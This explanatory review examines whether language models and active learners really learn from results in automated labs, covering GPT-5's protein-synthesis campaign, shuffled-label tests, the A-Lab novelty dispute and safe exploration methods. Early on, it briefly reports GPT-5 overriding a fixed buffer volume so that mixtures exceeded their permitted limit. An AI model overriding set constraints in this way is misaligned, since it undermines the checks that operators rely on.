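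A language model can help choose experiments because its training covers a lot of chemistry and biology. It can often make a sensible guess about which of 18,000 genes to test first, while a Gaussian process with no data has no basis for choosing. The reason to keep a statistical model is that it updates its predictions by a fixed rule and records how uncertain they are. It's less clear whether a language model learns from the results after its first guesses. A campaign can improve for many other reasons, and these are hard to separate, as a large campaign run with GPT-5 shows.

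### GPT-5 in a cloud laboratory

Ginkgo Bioworks has an automated laboratory in Boston that people can operate remotely through software. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected it to OpenAI's GPT-5 to look for a cheaper way to make proteins without living cells. The method, cell-free protein synthesis, mixes an extract of broken-up bacteria with DNA that encodes the protein, plus salts, sugars, amino acids and other chemicals. The test protein glows green, so an instrument can measure how much each mixture produces.

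Each round had four stages.

1. GPT-5 designed a batch of plates. Each plate held four copies of 78 mixtures, along with standards and controls.
2. A program checked the designs against a validation schema, a set of rules about the plate layout, the number of copies, the chemicals in stock and the permitted volumes. GPT-5 produced twice as many designs as the laboratory needed, because some failed.
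3. Robots prepared the mixtures, usually left them to react for 20 hours, and measured the glow.
4. Software sent the protein yields back to GPT-5, which wrote notes on the results and designed the next batch.

The schema checked only whether the robots could run an experiment and didn't assess whether it was worth running. Two of the 480 plates that ran had basic design errors. On one, GPT-5 had overridden a fixed buffer volume, so the mixtures exceeded their 20-microlitre limit. On the other, a unit-conversion error left every well with only glucose and ribose. This 0.4% error rate covers only designs that had passed the checks, so GPT-5 on its own probably made errors more often.

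The conditions changed between rounds, which Smith and colleagues number from 0 to 5.

| Step | Plates | Different mixtures | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 had no examples or earlier results |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | GPT-5 had the yields from Step 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Staff had bought some of the extra chemicals GPT-5 suggested |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | GPT-5 had internet access, data-analysis software, more detailed measurements and a rival group's paper; staff had improved the DNA template and the extract |
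| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | No major change |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | A rubric written by experts scored GPT-5's reasoning to decide which designs to run |

The cheapest mixture made the protein for $422 per gram. The best earlier recipe, from the rival paper, cost $698.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives larger totals than the table, with more than 36,000 different mixtures on 580 plates. Smith and colleagues repeat those totals in their discussion, but their results section gives 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates, and the individual rounds add up to 28,008 mixtures on the same number of plates. Neither source explains the differences. Counting some mixtures in more than one round would make the sum of the rounds too large, but it is 1,519 lower than the total in the results section. The 480 plates had room for 37,440 mixtures, so the figure of 36,000 may include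 repeats, but repeats wouldn't explain the extra 100 plates. The better-supported figures are 480 plates and between 28,000 and 30,000 mixtures.

### Where the saving came from

The cost per gram is the cost of a litre of the mixture divided by the grams of protein it yields. The earlier recipe cost $1,676 per litre and yielded 2.4 grams, or $698 per gram. The new one yielded 3.04 grams at $422 per gram, so a litre cost about $1,283.

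The extract and the DNA made up more than 90% of the earlier recipe's cost. That recipe used 30% extract and 8.7 nanomoles of DNA per litre, while Ginkgo's standard protocol used 25% and 5 nanomoles per litre. GPT-5 varied the other ingredients, whose cost fell from $60 to $26 per gram of protein. These figures give a rough breakdown of the saving if the $26 applies to the cheapest recipe.

| Change, added in turn | Cost per gram |
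|---|---|
| Earlier recipe | $698 |
| Less extract and DNA | about $562 |
| Cheaper other ingredients | about $535 |
| Higher yield | $422 |

About half of the saving therefore came from amounts that were fixed in the protocol. GPT-5 may still have contributed to this half, because using less extract and DNA could have lowered the yield if the other ingredients hadn't compensated.

Yields and costs improved sharply in Step 3, when GPT-5 received new tools and the rival paper. Staff had just changed the DNA template and the way they prepared the extract, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. The $698 figure also comes from the rival paper's numbers, not from a side-by-side test using Ginkgo's extract.

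There is better evidence that GPT-5 had useful chemical knowledge. Before it received the rival paper, it suggested several ingredients critical to that paper's savings, including ribose and potassium phosphate. The clearest sign that it learned from results is in Step 1, where it found cheaper mixtures than in Step 0, with about the same yield, using less than a quarter as many plates.

However, the main paper reports no comparison in which another method chose the mixtures. Smith and colleagues describe the selection in Steps 3 and 4 as "random", but they mean only that GPT-5's valid designs were run without a quality score. A proper control would have used the same chemicals, extract and DNA, but chosen the mixtures at random or with a Bayesian optimiser. Ten plates per round would have been enough to test 780 such mixtures.

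OpenAI acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one type of extract, and that people still had to improve the protocol and handle the chemicals. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the new recipes on 12 other proteins, it made enough of six of them to see on a standard gel.

### Shuffling the results

Another control, which is easier to run, keeps the language model but gives it false results. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) ran this random-label test on BioDiscoveryAgent, which uses a language model to choose genes to switch off in human cells. A gene counts as a hit if switching it off has a large effect on a chosen property, such as how much of an immune-signalling protein the cell makes. The agent chose 128 genes in each of five rounds, and the researchers looked up the results in published data.

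In one arm, the agent's prompt contained the true results, and in the other, the researchers shuffled those results among the genes it had tested. The table shows the average number of hits over five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. The last column is an upper bound on the average for random selection, because it assumes 18,000 genes and each dataset had slightly more.

| Dataset | Hits with true results | Hits with shuffled results | Random selection |
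|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | 59.4 | 57.6 | 23 |
| IFNG | 78.8 | 79.4 | 33 |
| Carnevale | 43.8 | 42.0 | 34 |
| Sanchez | 31.6 | 33.8 | 33 |
| Sanchez Down | 51.8 | 57.6 | 33 |

Across the five datasets, the agent found 265 hits with true results and 270 with shuffled ones. Two much smaller open models, from the Llama and Qwen families, also found slightly more hits in total with shuffled results. On IL2 and IFNG, Claude did more than twice as well as random selection, so it clearly had some information about the genes. But it had this information before the first experiment, and the results added nothing measurable.

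The test shows whether a loop is closed in any useful sense. Let $x_{1:t}$ be the experiments so far and $y_{1:t}$ their results. If

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}, y_{1:t}) = P(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}),$$

the results have no influence on the next choice. The agent could then have written its whole list of 640 genes in advance, and the laboratory could have tested them all at once instead of waiting for each round. Sending results back to a model doesn't make it an active learner unless it uses them.

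Gupta and colleagues compared the number of hits, not the genes chosen. An agent that responds to every result, including false ones, might choose different genes in the two arms and still find equally many hits. Hur and Lee (2026), in *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck*, describe the test as requiring an agent's selections to change. That standard is too easy in one respect, because an agent that responds to noise would pass it. Someone paying for experiments needs an agent that finds more hits with true results than with shuffled ones, by more than the usual variation between runs.

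The test also needs data that a learner could learn from. IL2 clearly met this requirement, because a Gaussian process found an average of 148 hits there. On the next three datasets in the table, the Gaussian process found only 22 to 28, fewer than expected from random selection. A simpler linear model with an upper confidence bound did better on IFNG, finding 72 to 74. Gupta and colleagues conclude that statistical methods consistently beat the agents. That is nearly true for the small language models, but Claude found more hits than either statistical method on three of the five datasets.

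### Newer models overreact

Recent models do seem to respond to results, though often badly. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five frontier language models on seven datasets covering proteins, chemical reactions, molecules and catalysts. The models chose batches of experiments, and the researchers looked up each result in existing data. A score of 0 matched random selection, and a score of 1 matched the best statistical model for that dataset.

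Akke and colleagues ran every task in three versions to find out how much the models relied on prior knowledge. The first gave the real names and properties of the chemicals, the second replaced the names with generic labels but kept the properties, and the third, called "blind", replaced everything with meaningless codes. In the blind version, a model can beat random selection only by learning from the results, so this version partly serves as a random-label test.

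Language models that were told the chemistry had an advantage of about one batch of experiments over those that were not, but the 95% interval ran from −0.2 to 2.6 batches. With full information, the language models beat the best statistical model on two datasets, which covered solar-cell materials and self-assembling small molecules, but not on the other five. No set-up beat the average statistical model across all seven datasets. Prior knowledge was sometimes harmful. For example, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the ligand (a molecule that attaches to the metal in a catalyst) that gave the best results.

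The researchers then measured how the models' beliefs changed. Suppose $b_t$ is the probability that a model gives to a certain ligand being part of the best recipe. For a rational learner,

$$\mathbb{E}[b_{t+1} \mid b_t] = b_t.$$

The next result may well change the learner's belief, but the learner can't know in which direction. If it expected the result to lower a probability, it should have lowered that probability already. The language models' high probabilities tended to fall and their low ones tended to rise, so their earlier beliefs had been too extreme.

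A second measure compares how far a learner's beliefs move with how much its uncertainty falls. Suppose the learner's probability $b$ goes from 0.5 to 0.9 and back to 0.5. The squared changes add up to $0.4^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.32$, but the learner ends up as uncertain as it began. A rational learner may do this occasionally, but on average its squared changes equal the reduction in its uncertainty, measured as $b(1-b)$. The language models' beliefs moved too much in all three versions of the task.

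Another language model had extracted these beliefs from the written reasoning, an imperfect method. Akke and colleagues corrected for measurement noise, which would make even a rational learner appear to overreact. They also estimated beliefs from the experiments the models chose, and the two estimates agreed well.

Overreaction is compatible with the earlier finding that shuffled results did no harm, because a model that overreacts to each measurement may change its choices a great deal without improving them. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so the newer models may be better at using results.

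The newer models also stayed too close to what they had already tried. Models that wrote out their reasoning covered less of the search space than a simple rule that randomly changes one part of the best recipe so far. Their reasoning mentioned exploration 92% of the time, but how strongly a model intended to explore was unrelated to how new or unusual its choices were. Removing the list of past experiments from the prompt restored exploration, which suggests that the list draws the models towards familiar recipes.

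### A benchmark that fixed plans usually fail

*Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) gives more encouraging evidence about the newest models. The benchmark has six campaigns in biology, chemistry and materials science. In each, an agent orders batches of experiments over three or four rounds, then delivers a program that ranks designs whose results it hasn't seen. To pass, the agent has to find enough good designs, and its program has to rank the unseen ones well. Five campaigns return measurements from published experiments, and the sixth uses a computer model of catalysts.

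Wen and Liu set the pass marks so that simple strategies that ignore their results would pass at most 10% of the time, or about two trials in 18. GPT-6 Astra passed 13 of its 18 trials (72%) and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 (67%). Eight other models did worse, and five of those passed no more than two. With so few trials, the difference between the top two is not evidence that one is better, but both did far better than a simple strategy that ignores its results would.

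The strongest models are therefore probably learning from results. This is weaker evidence than a random-label test, because a model may have learned enough chemistry in training to write a much better fixed plan than the ones Wen and Liu tried, and some of the published data may have been in its training set.

Two of the campaigns suggest that prior knowledge matters in some searches and learning from experiments matters in others. In the search for biosensors, the successful trials had a 70% hit rate in the first round, before the agent had received any results. In the search for magnetic alloys, the successful trials found most of their hits in the last two rounds. The alloys have two separate groups of good compositions, but the published literature points to only one, and nine of the 30 trials never reached the other.

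A pass doesn't show that a language model can replace a statistical optimiser either, because the agents could write and run programs and so could have built statistical models of their own. Each campaign also has a reference solution, an adaptive program that any of the agents could have written, and the reference passes in all six. Wen and Liu set the pass marks so that the reference would clear them by at least 10%, so comparing it with the agents isn't fair. But its passes show that the campaigns can be solved without a language model making choices along the way.

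### Experts with the same number of experiments

People can still choose better than a language model when the number of experiments is limited. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) summarises a search for a catalyst with 25 adjustable variables. With 160 experiments, a team of experts found a catalyst that was more active on average than those from two runs by a language model. The model kept to a narrow range of mixtures, as Akke and colleagues' models did, and made reasoning errors that were found only when people checked its work.

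The experts spent 34.7 hours thinking about the experiments, or about 13 minutes on each. The model needed about one hour, and its campaign ran twice as fast. If materials are expensive, the experts' better choices justify the extra time. The model could run 320 experiments in the time the experts' campaign took if materials are cheap, and the comparison doesn't show who would do better in that case. It also involves only one team and two runs.

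### Leaving the choice to a statistical rule

A language model that is bad at choosing the next experiment can still have useful knowledge. Gupta and colleagues built a hybrid that asks a language model for only five genes or molecules per round. A program then compares numerical descriptions of the candidates and fills the batch with the nearest untested neighbours of those five. The hybrid beat BioDiscoveryAgent and matched or beat the statistical methods across the team's benchmarks. It relies on similar candidates having similar effects, and it doesn't require the model to learn much from the results.

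Language models can also propose explanations for a statistical rule to test. Suppose a chemist has measured a reaction's rate at two concentrations $C$ of its starting material, and two formulas fit both measurements exactly:

$$r = \frac{2C}{1 + C} \qquad \text{and} \qquad r = C^{0.74}.$$

At $C = 0.3$, the formulas predict rates of 0.46 and 0.41, which a noisy measurement might not distinguish. At $C = 10$, they predict 1.8 and 5.5, so the second experiment is the better choice. A program can find it by calculating where the predictions differ most.

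*LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on this principle. A small language model proposes many possible mechanisms, and a larger one narrows them down and suggests where to look. The system then chooses experiments for which the mechanisms predict different results. Once one mechanism seems well supported, the system switches to experiments that refine the details of that mechanism. In simulations without measurement noise, it recovered the exact formula for 35.1% of 57 enzyme reactions. Kabra and colleagues report that it needed between a fifth and half as many experiments as the strongest competing methods.

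Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, restricts the language model to a single task, which is proposing new formulas.

1. Start with nine textbook formulas and up to 12 more from the language model.
2. Fit each formula to the data and give it a weight proportional to $e^{-\mathrm{BIC}/2}$. BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, is a score that rises with poor fit and with the number of adjustable constants.
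3. Run the experiment on which the formulas disagree most, taking their weights into account.
4. Update the weights. If even the best formula fits badly, ask the language model for more.
5. Repeat until the budget runs out.

Murphy compared this agent with LLM-AutoSciLab on the same 57 reactions, with up to 25 experiments each. Model Discovery Agent predicted new experiments more accurately from the same number of measurements, though not in every case. For one reaction with a simple power law, its error after 15 experiments was 0.115, above the pass mark of 0.05, while LLM-AutoSciLab's was 0.018. The comparison covers only 115 of 171 attempted runs, because LLM-AutoSciLab's results in the other 56 were not usable at every budget.

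Better choices of experiment probably explain only part of the difference. Both systems choose experiments by looking for disagreement, but they fit formulas in different ways. Model Discovery Agent also began with nine textbook formulas, and the benchmark consists of nine textbook mechanisms and 48 combinations, so it may have started with many of the formulas it needed.

Another of Murphy's tests shows how much fitting alone can matter. Two versions of the agent used the same experiments on a simulated nerve cell. The version that allowed for randomness in the cell had an error of 0.38, and the one that ignored it had an error of 7.41. Murphy also compared the agent's experiments with random ones to isolate the effect of choosing them, and cites "some evidence" that the agent's were better.

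### Supervising an optimiser

Möller and colleagues' system, La Agente Óptima, uses a language model as a supervisor. The model turns a scientist's request into a program that runs Bayesian optimisation. The program repeats the experimental loop by itself and alerts the model if something goes wrong or progress stalls. For every suggestion, the system stores the acquisition score and the predicted result with its uncertainty, so a person can later check why it ran a particular experiment.

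In one campaign, the goal was a liquid whose droplets would meet a surface at an angle within one degree of 65. When the measurements failed partway through, the agent noticed and fixed the problem. It brought the angle from 71.4 to 67.8 degrees, then concluded that the available ingredients probably couldn't reach the target and recommended changing them. A standard optimiser would have kept searching among the same ingredients. In a second campaign, the system raised a chemical reaction's yield from 30% to 59% in 23 experiments over five days. Möller and colleagues report that this campaign cost less and used much less starting material than one directed by people, but the comparison doesn't separate the agent's contribution from the optimiser's.

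Designers of these systems must also decide whether the language model may overrule the optimiser. Akke and colleagues gave their language models a tool containing the same statistical models they were competing against. With the tool, the language models explored more, but their scores didn't reliably improve, and their choices were only about as varied as those of a rule that always picks the highest predicted result. Hur and Lee propose passing both prior knowledge and results through a statistical model, partly so that researchers can measure what the results contribute, but they have not yet reported any tests.

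Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, describe Sara, a language-model agent that can accept, adjust or reject each of the optimiser's suggestions. Sara can also change the acquisition function or the limits of the search during a campaign. They report that it matched standard Bayesian optimisation without background information and beat it when given written hints about the problem. Sara may do better than Akke and colleagues' agents because it can reconfigure the optimiser instead of just consulting it, but this is only a guess, since the two groups used different benchmarks.

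## Checking what a closed loop claims to have found

When one system chooses an experiment, takes the measurement and interprets the result, an error in interpretation can look like a discovery. Suppose a laboratory tries up to six recipes for each of 57 materials, none of which can exist, and its software wrongly detects the target in 5% of samples. The chance of at least one false detection is $1 - 0.95^6 \approx 26\%$ per material, so the laboratory will report about 15 successes. Work on a material stops at the first detection, so nothing in the loop corrects a false success.

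Searches for the best recipe have a similar problem. If 100 recipes are equally good and each measurement has a standard error of 2, the highest of the 100 readings will be about 5 too high on average. Persistent errors are worse. If some recipes leave a residue that distorts the reading, an optimiser will move towards recipes that leave more of it, and exposing the fault takes a different kind of measurement.

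### A-Lab's 41 compounds

A-Lab, the automated materials laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, became the subject of a long dispute over whether it had made the compounds reported. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how it worked. Its targets were compounds from the Materials Project, a database of computed crystal structures, that calculations predict to be stable or nearly so. For each target, software trained on about 33,000 published procedures proposed up to five recipes. Robots mixed the powders, heated them, ground up the product and scanned it with X-rays. A neural network identified the compounds in the sample, and a second program checked the result. If no recipe gave a sample that was more than half target compound, an active-learning algorithm proposed new ones.

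According to Chemistry World (2024), the team originally reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days, a success rate of 71%.

The evidence was X-ray diffraction. The repeating layers of atoms in a crystal reflect X-rays strongly at certain angles, so a scan shows a series of peaks. The positions of the peaks depend on the spacing of the layers, and their heights depend on which atoms sit where. In Rietveld refinement, software calculates the peaks that a proposed structure would produce and adjusts the structure until the calculated peaks match the scan. A good match shows that the proposed structure is possible, but a different structure, or a mixture of several, may match just as well.

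### The critique

Soon after publication, the chemist Robert Palgrave of University College London criticised the analysis on X. He then worked with Leslie Schoop of Princeton and others on a full review, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). It covers 43 compounds, the original 41 plus two that A-Lab's team made after stepping in by hand. In seven of the 43, the target made up less than half the sample. In the other 36, Leeman and colleagues found four types of fault, and some compounds had more than one.

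| Fault | Compounds affected, out of 36 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The fit is so poor that it can't show what the sample contains | 18 | For Ba₂ZrSnO₆, two leftover ingredients and two known compounds explain the scan better |
| The structure fitted to the scan isn't the one predicted | 8 | Mg₃NiO₄, predicted as ordered but fitted as disordered |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered as predicted | 24 | Five compounds of lead and antimony |
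| The compound was already in the standard database | 3 | MgTi₄(PO₄)₆, reported in 1993 |

The most common fault involves disorder. In the predicted form of Mg₃NiO₄, magnesium and nickel atoms occupy separate places in a repeating pattern. In a disordered crystal, the two metals share one set of places at random. The usual calculations need a whole atom in every place, so the Materials Project lists only ordered structures. A compound can therefore look new in the database when chemists have long known its disordered form.

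Leeman and colleagues could test this for Mg₃NiO₄. The ordered form would produce an extra peak at an angle of about 21.1°, and the scan has none. The size of the crystal's repeating unit also fits a random mixture. The unit measures 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide, about 4.172 in nickel oxide and 4.203 in A-Lab's sample. Interpolating linearly between the two pure oxides gives about 26% nickel oxide for the sample, close to the 25% expected from mixing the ingredients. Chemists have studied these mixtures for many years.

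For other compounds, X-rays can't distinguish ordered from disordered arrangements of tin and antimony, because the two elements scatter X-rays almost equally. Chemists had reported disordered versions of all five lead-antimony compounds in the 1980s.

Leeman and colleagues accept that A-Lab made three of its 58 targets (5%) as predicted, and conclude that none of the 43 was new. They argue that anyone claiming a new material has to show that known materials explain the data less well. Their analysis is limited because they had to reconstruct the scans from published plots, and for many compounds they only matched the peaks to plausible known materials. They don't claim that their fits are definitive.

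### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, had answered Palgrave's first posts in December 2023. *Chemistry World* reports that he supplied more data and maintained that A-Lab had made the compounds. He agreed that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. A writer in *Chemistry in Australia* objected that a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature* gives such results authority.

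The journal published the correction in January 2026, according to Dairaghi's *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*. *Author Correction*, by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, made three main changes.

- They removed Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, which had been in the training data by mistake. That left 40 reported successes from 57 targets.
- They analysed the scans again by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40. The X-ray data for the other four were inconclusive. The success rate is now 63%.
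- They explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

These 36 compounds are not the same 36 that Leeman and colleagues sorted by fault. The paper's title has also changed. The original title included the words "novel materials" and still appears in an announcement from one author's university, the University of Minnesota's *Collaborative breakthrough AI research involving Assistant Professor Chris Bartel published in Nature*. A one-sentence summary in the corrected paper still gives 41 novel compounds from 58 targets.

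A-Lab's team has a good case that the laboratory worked. They had the original data, and they report that each of the 36 scans fits satisfactorily only if the target is included. Reviewers assessed this second analysis. The team counts a disordered version of a target as a success, which makes sense if the aim is to test whether software can find a recipe for a compound without being given one. Known compounds are a fair test of that ability, just as published gene functions were a fair test of Adam.

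The critics have the better case on discovery. Most readers would take "41 novel compounds" to mean new to science, and the authors no longer claim that. Atomic order can also change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties, so making the disordered form doesn't confirm a prediction about the ordered one.

The two sides still disagree about the samples with poor fits. The second analysis used the same X-ray scans as the first, so it checked the interpretation but not the measurement. Measuring each sample's chemical composition would help, as would neutron diffraction, which can distinguish some metals that are hard to tell apart with X-rays.

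The problem extends beyond one laboratory. Juelsholt (2025), in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, warns that prediction tools still often misclassify known disordered materials as new ordered ones. He cites TaCr₂O₆, a material predicted by Microsoft's MatterGen that turned out to be disordered when chemists made it. Dairaghi reports that A-Lab's group has since published a method that flags ambiguous scans for a human expert.

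### How much the choosing added

Even if all 36 successes are right, most of them provide little evidence about active learning, because recipes based on the literature produced 30 of them. The active-learning stage added the other six.

In that stage, the algorithm repeats a failed recipe at a temperature 300 °C lower to see which intermediate compounds form. It then looks for ingredients that avoid intermediates with little energy left to drive the final reaction. For CaFe₂P₂O₉, the first route passed through two phosphates that left only 8 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom. A new route left 77 meV per atom, and the yield rose by about 70%. This is the one compound whose analysis Leeman and colleagues found convincing, although another group had already reported the compound. But Szymanski and colleagues don't compare the algorithm with another way of choosing the extra recipes, so some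 of the six might have come simply from trying more recipes.

Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, review the usual measure of what a loop contributes, the acceleration factor:

$$AF = \frac{n_{\text{ref}}}{n_{\text{loop}}}.$$

Here $n_{\text{loop}}$ is the number of experiments the loop needs to reach a given result, and $n_{\text{ref}}$ is the number a reference method needs. If the reference is random search and a fraction $p$ of all recipes is good enough, the chance of finding a good enough recipe reaches 50% after $n$ experiments, where $(1-p)^n = 1/2$. The loop's figures in this table are invented.

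| Goal | Random experiments for an even chance | Loop's experiments | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recipe in the top 5% | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| A recipe in the top 1% | 69 | 12 | 6 |
| A recipe in the top 0.1% | 693 | 20 | 35 |

Researchers can therefore report a factor of 2 or 35 for the same loop, depending on the goal. The formula also gives a quick check on results from fast equipment. PoLARIS ran 120 experiments in its search for bright crystals, and 120 random recipes would have an even chance of including one in the top 0.6%.

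Adesiji and colleagues found 111 studies of self-driving laboratories, only 40% of which reported a benchmark. They list 33 acceleration factors from the wider literature on materials experiments. These range from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6 and about half between 3 and 18. They summarise this as six times faster than random sampling, but some of the figures compare a loop with a regular grid or another algorithm. The 19 that compare a learning method with random search have a median of 5. Laboratories may also be more likely to publish good benchmark results, which would make these figures too high.

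One campaign, a search for tough mechanical structures, appears in the list with factors of both 18 and 56 because the researchers used two goals. Its enhancement factor, the loop's best result divided by the reference's best after the same number of experiments, was about 1.2. The loop saved a lot of work but didn't find a much better structure. The enhancement factor also has an upper limit. If the best possible recipe scores 100 and the median recipe scores 80, even a perfect algorithm can score at most 1.25 times as high as one typical random experiment.

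Comparisons with people are rare. In one test on a one-variable problem, Bayesian optimisation needed ten experiments and experts needed 13 or 14. In another, 50 expert chemists and an optimiser worked on the same ten-variable reaction. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but the optimiser had overtaken them by the fifteenth.

### Replays and repeated runs

Most of these factors come from replays of finished experiments, in which the algorithm requests results that already exist, as in the chest X-ray study. Researchers know the best recipe in the set, so they can tell how close each method came to it.

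In a replay, however, the algorithm can choose only recipes that somebody has already tried. Each recipe usually has a single stored result, so one that came out well by chance comes out well in every run. The equipment never breaks down. If the algorithm uses a language model, the published results may have been in its training data. The algorithm is also scored against the stored interpretations, even where they are wrong. A replay of A-Lab's 2023 results would have rewarded an algorithm for finding the recipes whose products A-Lab had misidentified.

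A replay makes it easy to run a method many times, which matters because random search depends heavily on luck. When 1% of recipes are good enough, about one random campaign in ten will find one within 11 experiments, and one in ten will still be searching after 229. If a loop always needs 12 experiments, comparing it with a single random campaign could easily give a speedup factor anywhere from 0.9 to 19. The loop's results vary too, so both methods need repeated runs. A laboratory that can't run many physical campaigns can use replays to measure the variation, then run a few real ones to check that the advantage remains despite actual noise and breakdowns.

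### What the system had been told

An acceleration factor doesn't show where a system's ideas came from. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system, whose function is still unknown, in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 Claude agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours and picked out 20 enzyme genes worth a closer look. Next to one of them, an agent noticed short DNA repeats resembling those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind a widely used gene-editing tool. Anthropic said that its scientists only gave the initial instructions and ran the laboratory experiments.

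Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his group had studied the same system for four years. The work was unpublished, but The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the group had shared key findings with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre is concerned that Anthropic trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team has no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* finds no established evidence that Anthropic used his work.

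If Mestre's account is right, his group found the system first, but Claude could still have found it independently. Checking that would require the exact prompts, which Anthropic's scientists didn't describe, along with the agents' logs and an outside search of the training data. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that the prompt asked for "interesting new examples" of this type of enzyme, a broad request that still limited the search to one family. An answer can reach a system through its training, but also through a prompt or a document that an agent reads, as a rival group's recipe reached GPT-5 during its protein campaign.

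### What a reviewer should ask for

Leeman and colleagues point out that a robotic laboratory may be no faster than an ordinary one if people have to analyse every sample. A reviewer can instead have outside experts check a random selection. If four of 40 claims are wrong, checking ten at random has a 70% chance of catching at least one error. For the claims that matter most, a reviewer should ask for the following.

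1. **Raw data from every attempt, including failures.** The number of attempts shows how many chances the software had to report a false success.
2. **Results from decoys.** These are samples that can't contain the target, for instance because an essential ingredient is missing. If the software reports no successes in 60 decoys, its false-detection rate is probably below 5%.
3. **The best explanation that uses only known materials or mechanisms**, set beside the new one.
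4. **A second kind of measurement**, interpreted by someone outside the project. For a new solid, this should include its chemical composition.
5. **A repeat in another laboratory**, working from the written recipe.
6. **A definition of "new" and the date of the literature search.** The three compounds that A-Lab made as predicted had all appeared in print between 2021 and 2023, after the 2021 database snapshot that Google DeepMind used for its predictions.
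7. **A reference campaign** with the same equipment, ingredients and budget, a goal fixed in advance, and several runs of each method.
8. **A list of everything the system received beforehand**, including training data, documents, prompts and hints from staff.

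## Limiting the harm a query can do

Checking a result can correct a false claim, but it can't undo a burst pipe or an injury caused by the experiment. Active learners are especially likely to propose dangerous experiments because most acquisition functions favour inputs about which the model is uncertain, and a model is most uncertain about settings far from any already tried. People have often avoided those settings for good reason. An engine's operators have plenty of data at ordinary pressures and none at pressures that would crack the fuel line, so a learner that looks only for information will eventually propose a dangerous pressure.

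The protections differ mainly in who or what judges the danger: the learner's own model, a person who looks at an imagined situation, a person on call, or a rule the learner can't change.

### Querying only what is probably safe

Suppose a reactor must stay below 100 degrees, and a Gaussian process predicts each recipe's peak temperature. A common rule allows a recipe only if the prediction plus two standard deviations is below the limit.

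| Recipe | Predicted peak | Standard deviation | Peak plus two deviations | Decision | Chance of exceeding 100, if the model is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 3 | 96 | allowed | 0.04% |
| B | 88 | 8 | 104 | refused | 6.7% |

The rule excludes B, even though its predicted peak is lower, because the model's prediction for B is less certain. A learner that chose queries only for their information would pick B for the same reason.

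The margin applies to a single query, and the risks add up over a campaign. A recipe at the very edge of the rule has a 2.3% chance of breaking the limit, and 50 independent recipes like that have a 68% chance of breaking it at least once. Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong (2024), in *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes*, a corrected version of a 2018 conference paper, divide the acceptable risk among the queries. If a campaign of $N$ queries may fail with probability at most $\delta$, each query may fail with probability at most

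$$\alpha = \frac{\delta}{N}.$$

The chance that at least one query fails is no more than the sum of the separate chances, $N\alpha = \delta$. To keep the total risk within 5% over 50 queries, $\alpha$ is set to 0.1%, and the margin grows to 3.1 standard deviations. Recipe A still passes, at 99.3 degrees. Over 250 queries, the margin is 3.5 standard deviations, and recipe A fails, at 100.6 degrees.

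The learner picks the most informative candidate among those that pass a safety check. Schreiter et al. (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, used a model to separate safe settings from unsafe ones and an entropy score to choose where to measure. They proved an upper bound on the probability of failure and tested the method on a task that involves holding a pendulum upright.

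Zimmer and colleagues extended this approach from single measurements to short trajectories, which suit machines whose state depends on the recent past. In simulations, their method reduced the model's error and mapped the safe region faster than choosing randomly among trajectories that passed the same safety check. They also tried it on a fuel-injection system whose pressure must not exceed 18 megapascals. An expert chose a safe point, the researchers recorded 25 trajectories around it, and the learner planned 250 more.

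The comparison with random selection on the injection system used an $\alpha$ of at least 0.5, so the learner could run a trajectory that had an even chance of exceeding the limit. For a 5% risk over 250 trajectories, the formula would have given 0.0002. The comparison therefore barely tests the guarantee. The system interrupted any trajectory that exceeded the maximum pressure, which is probably why the researchers could use such a loose threshold. Zimmer and colleagues point out that a learner required to be completely safe would never leave its starting region.

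Learning which settings are safe also uses up queries. Turchetta et al., in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, use fewer with an add-on that takes suggestions from any learner and investigates their safety only when the learner needs that information.

### How the safe region grows

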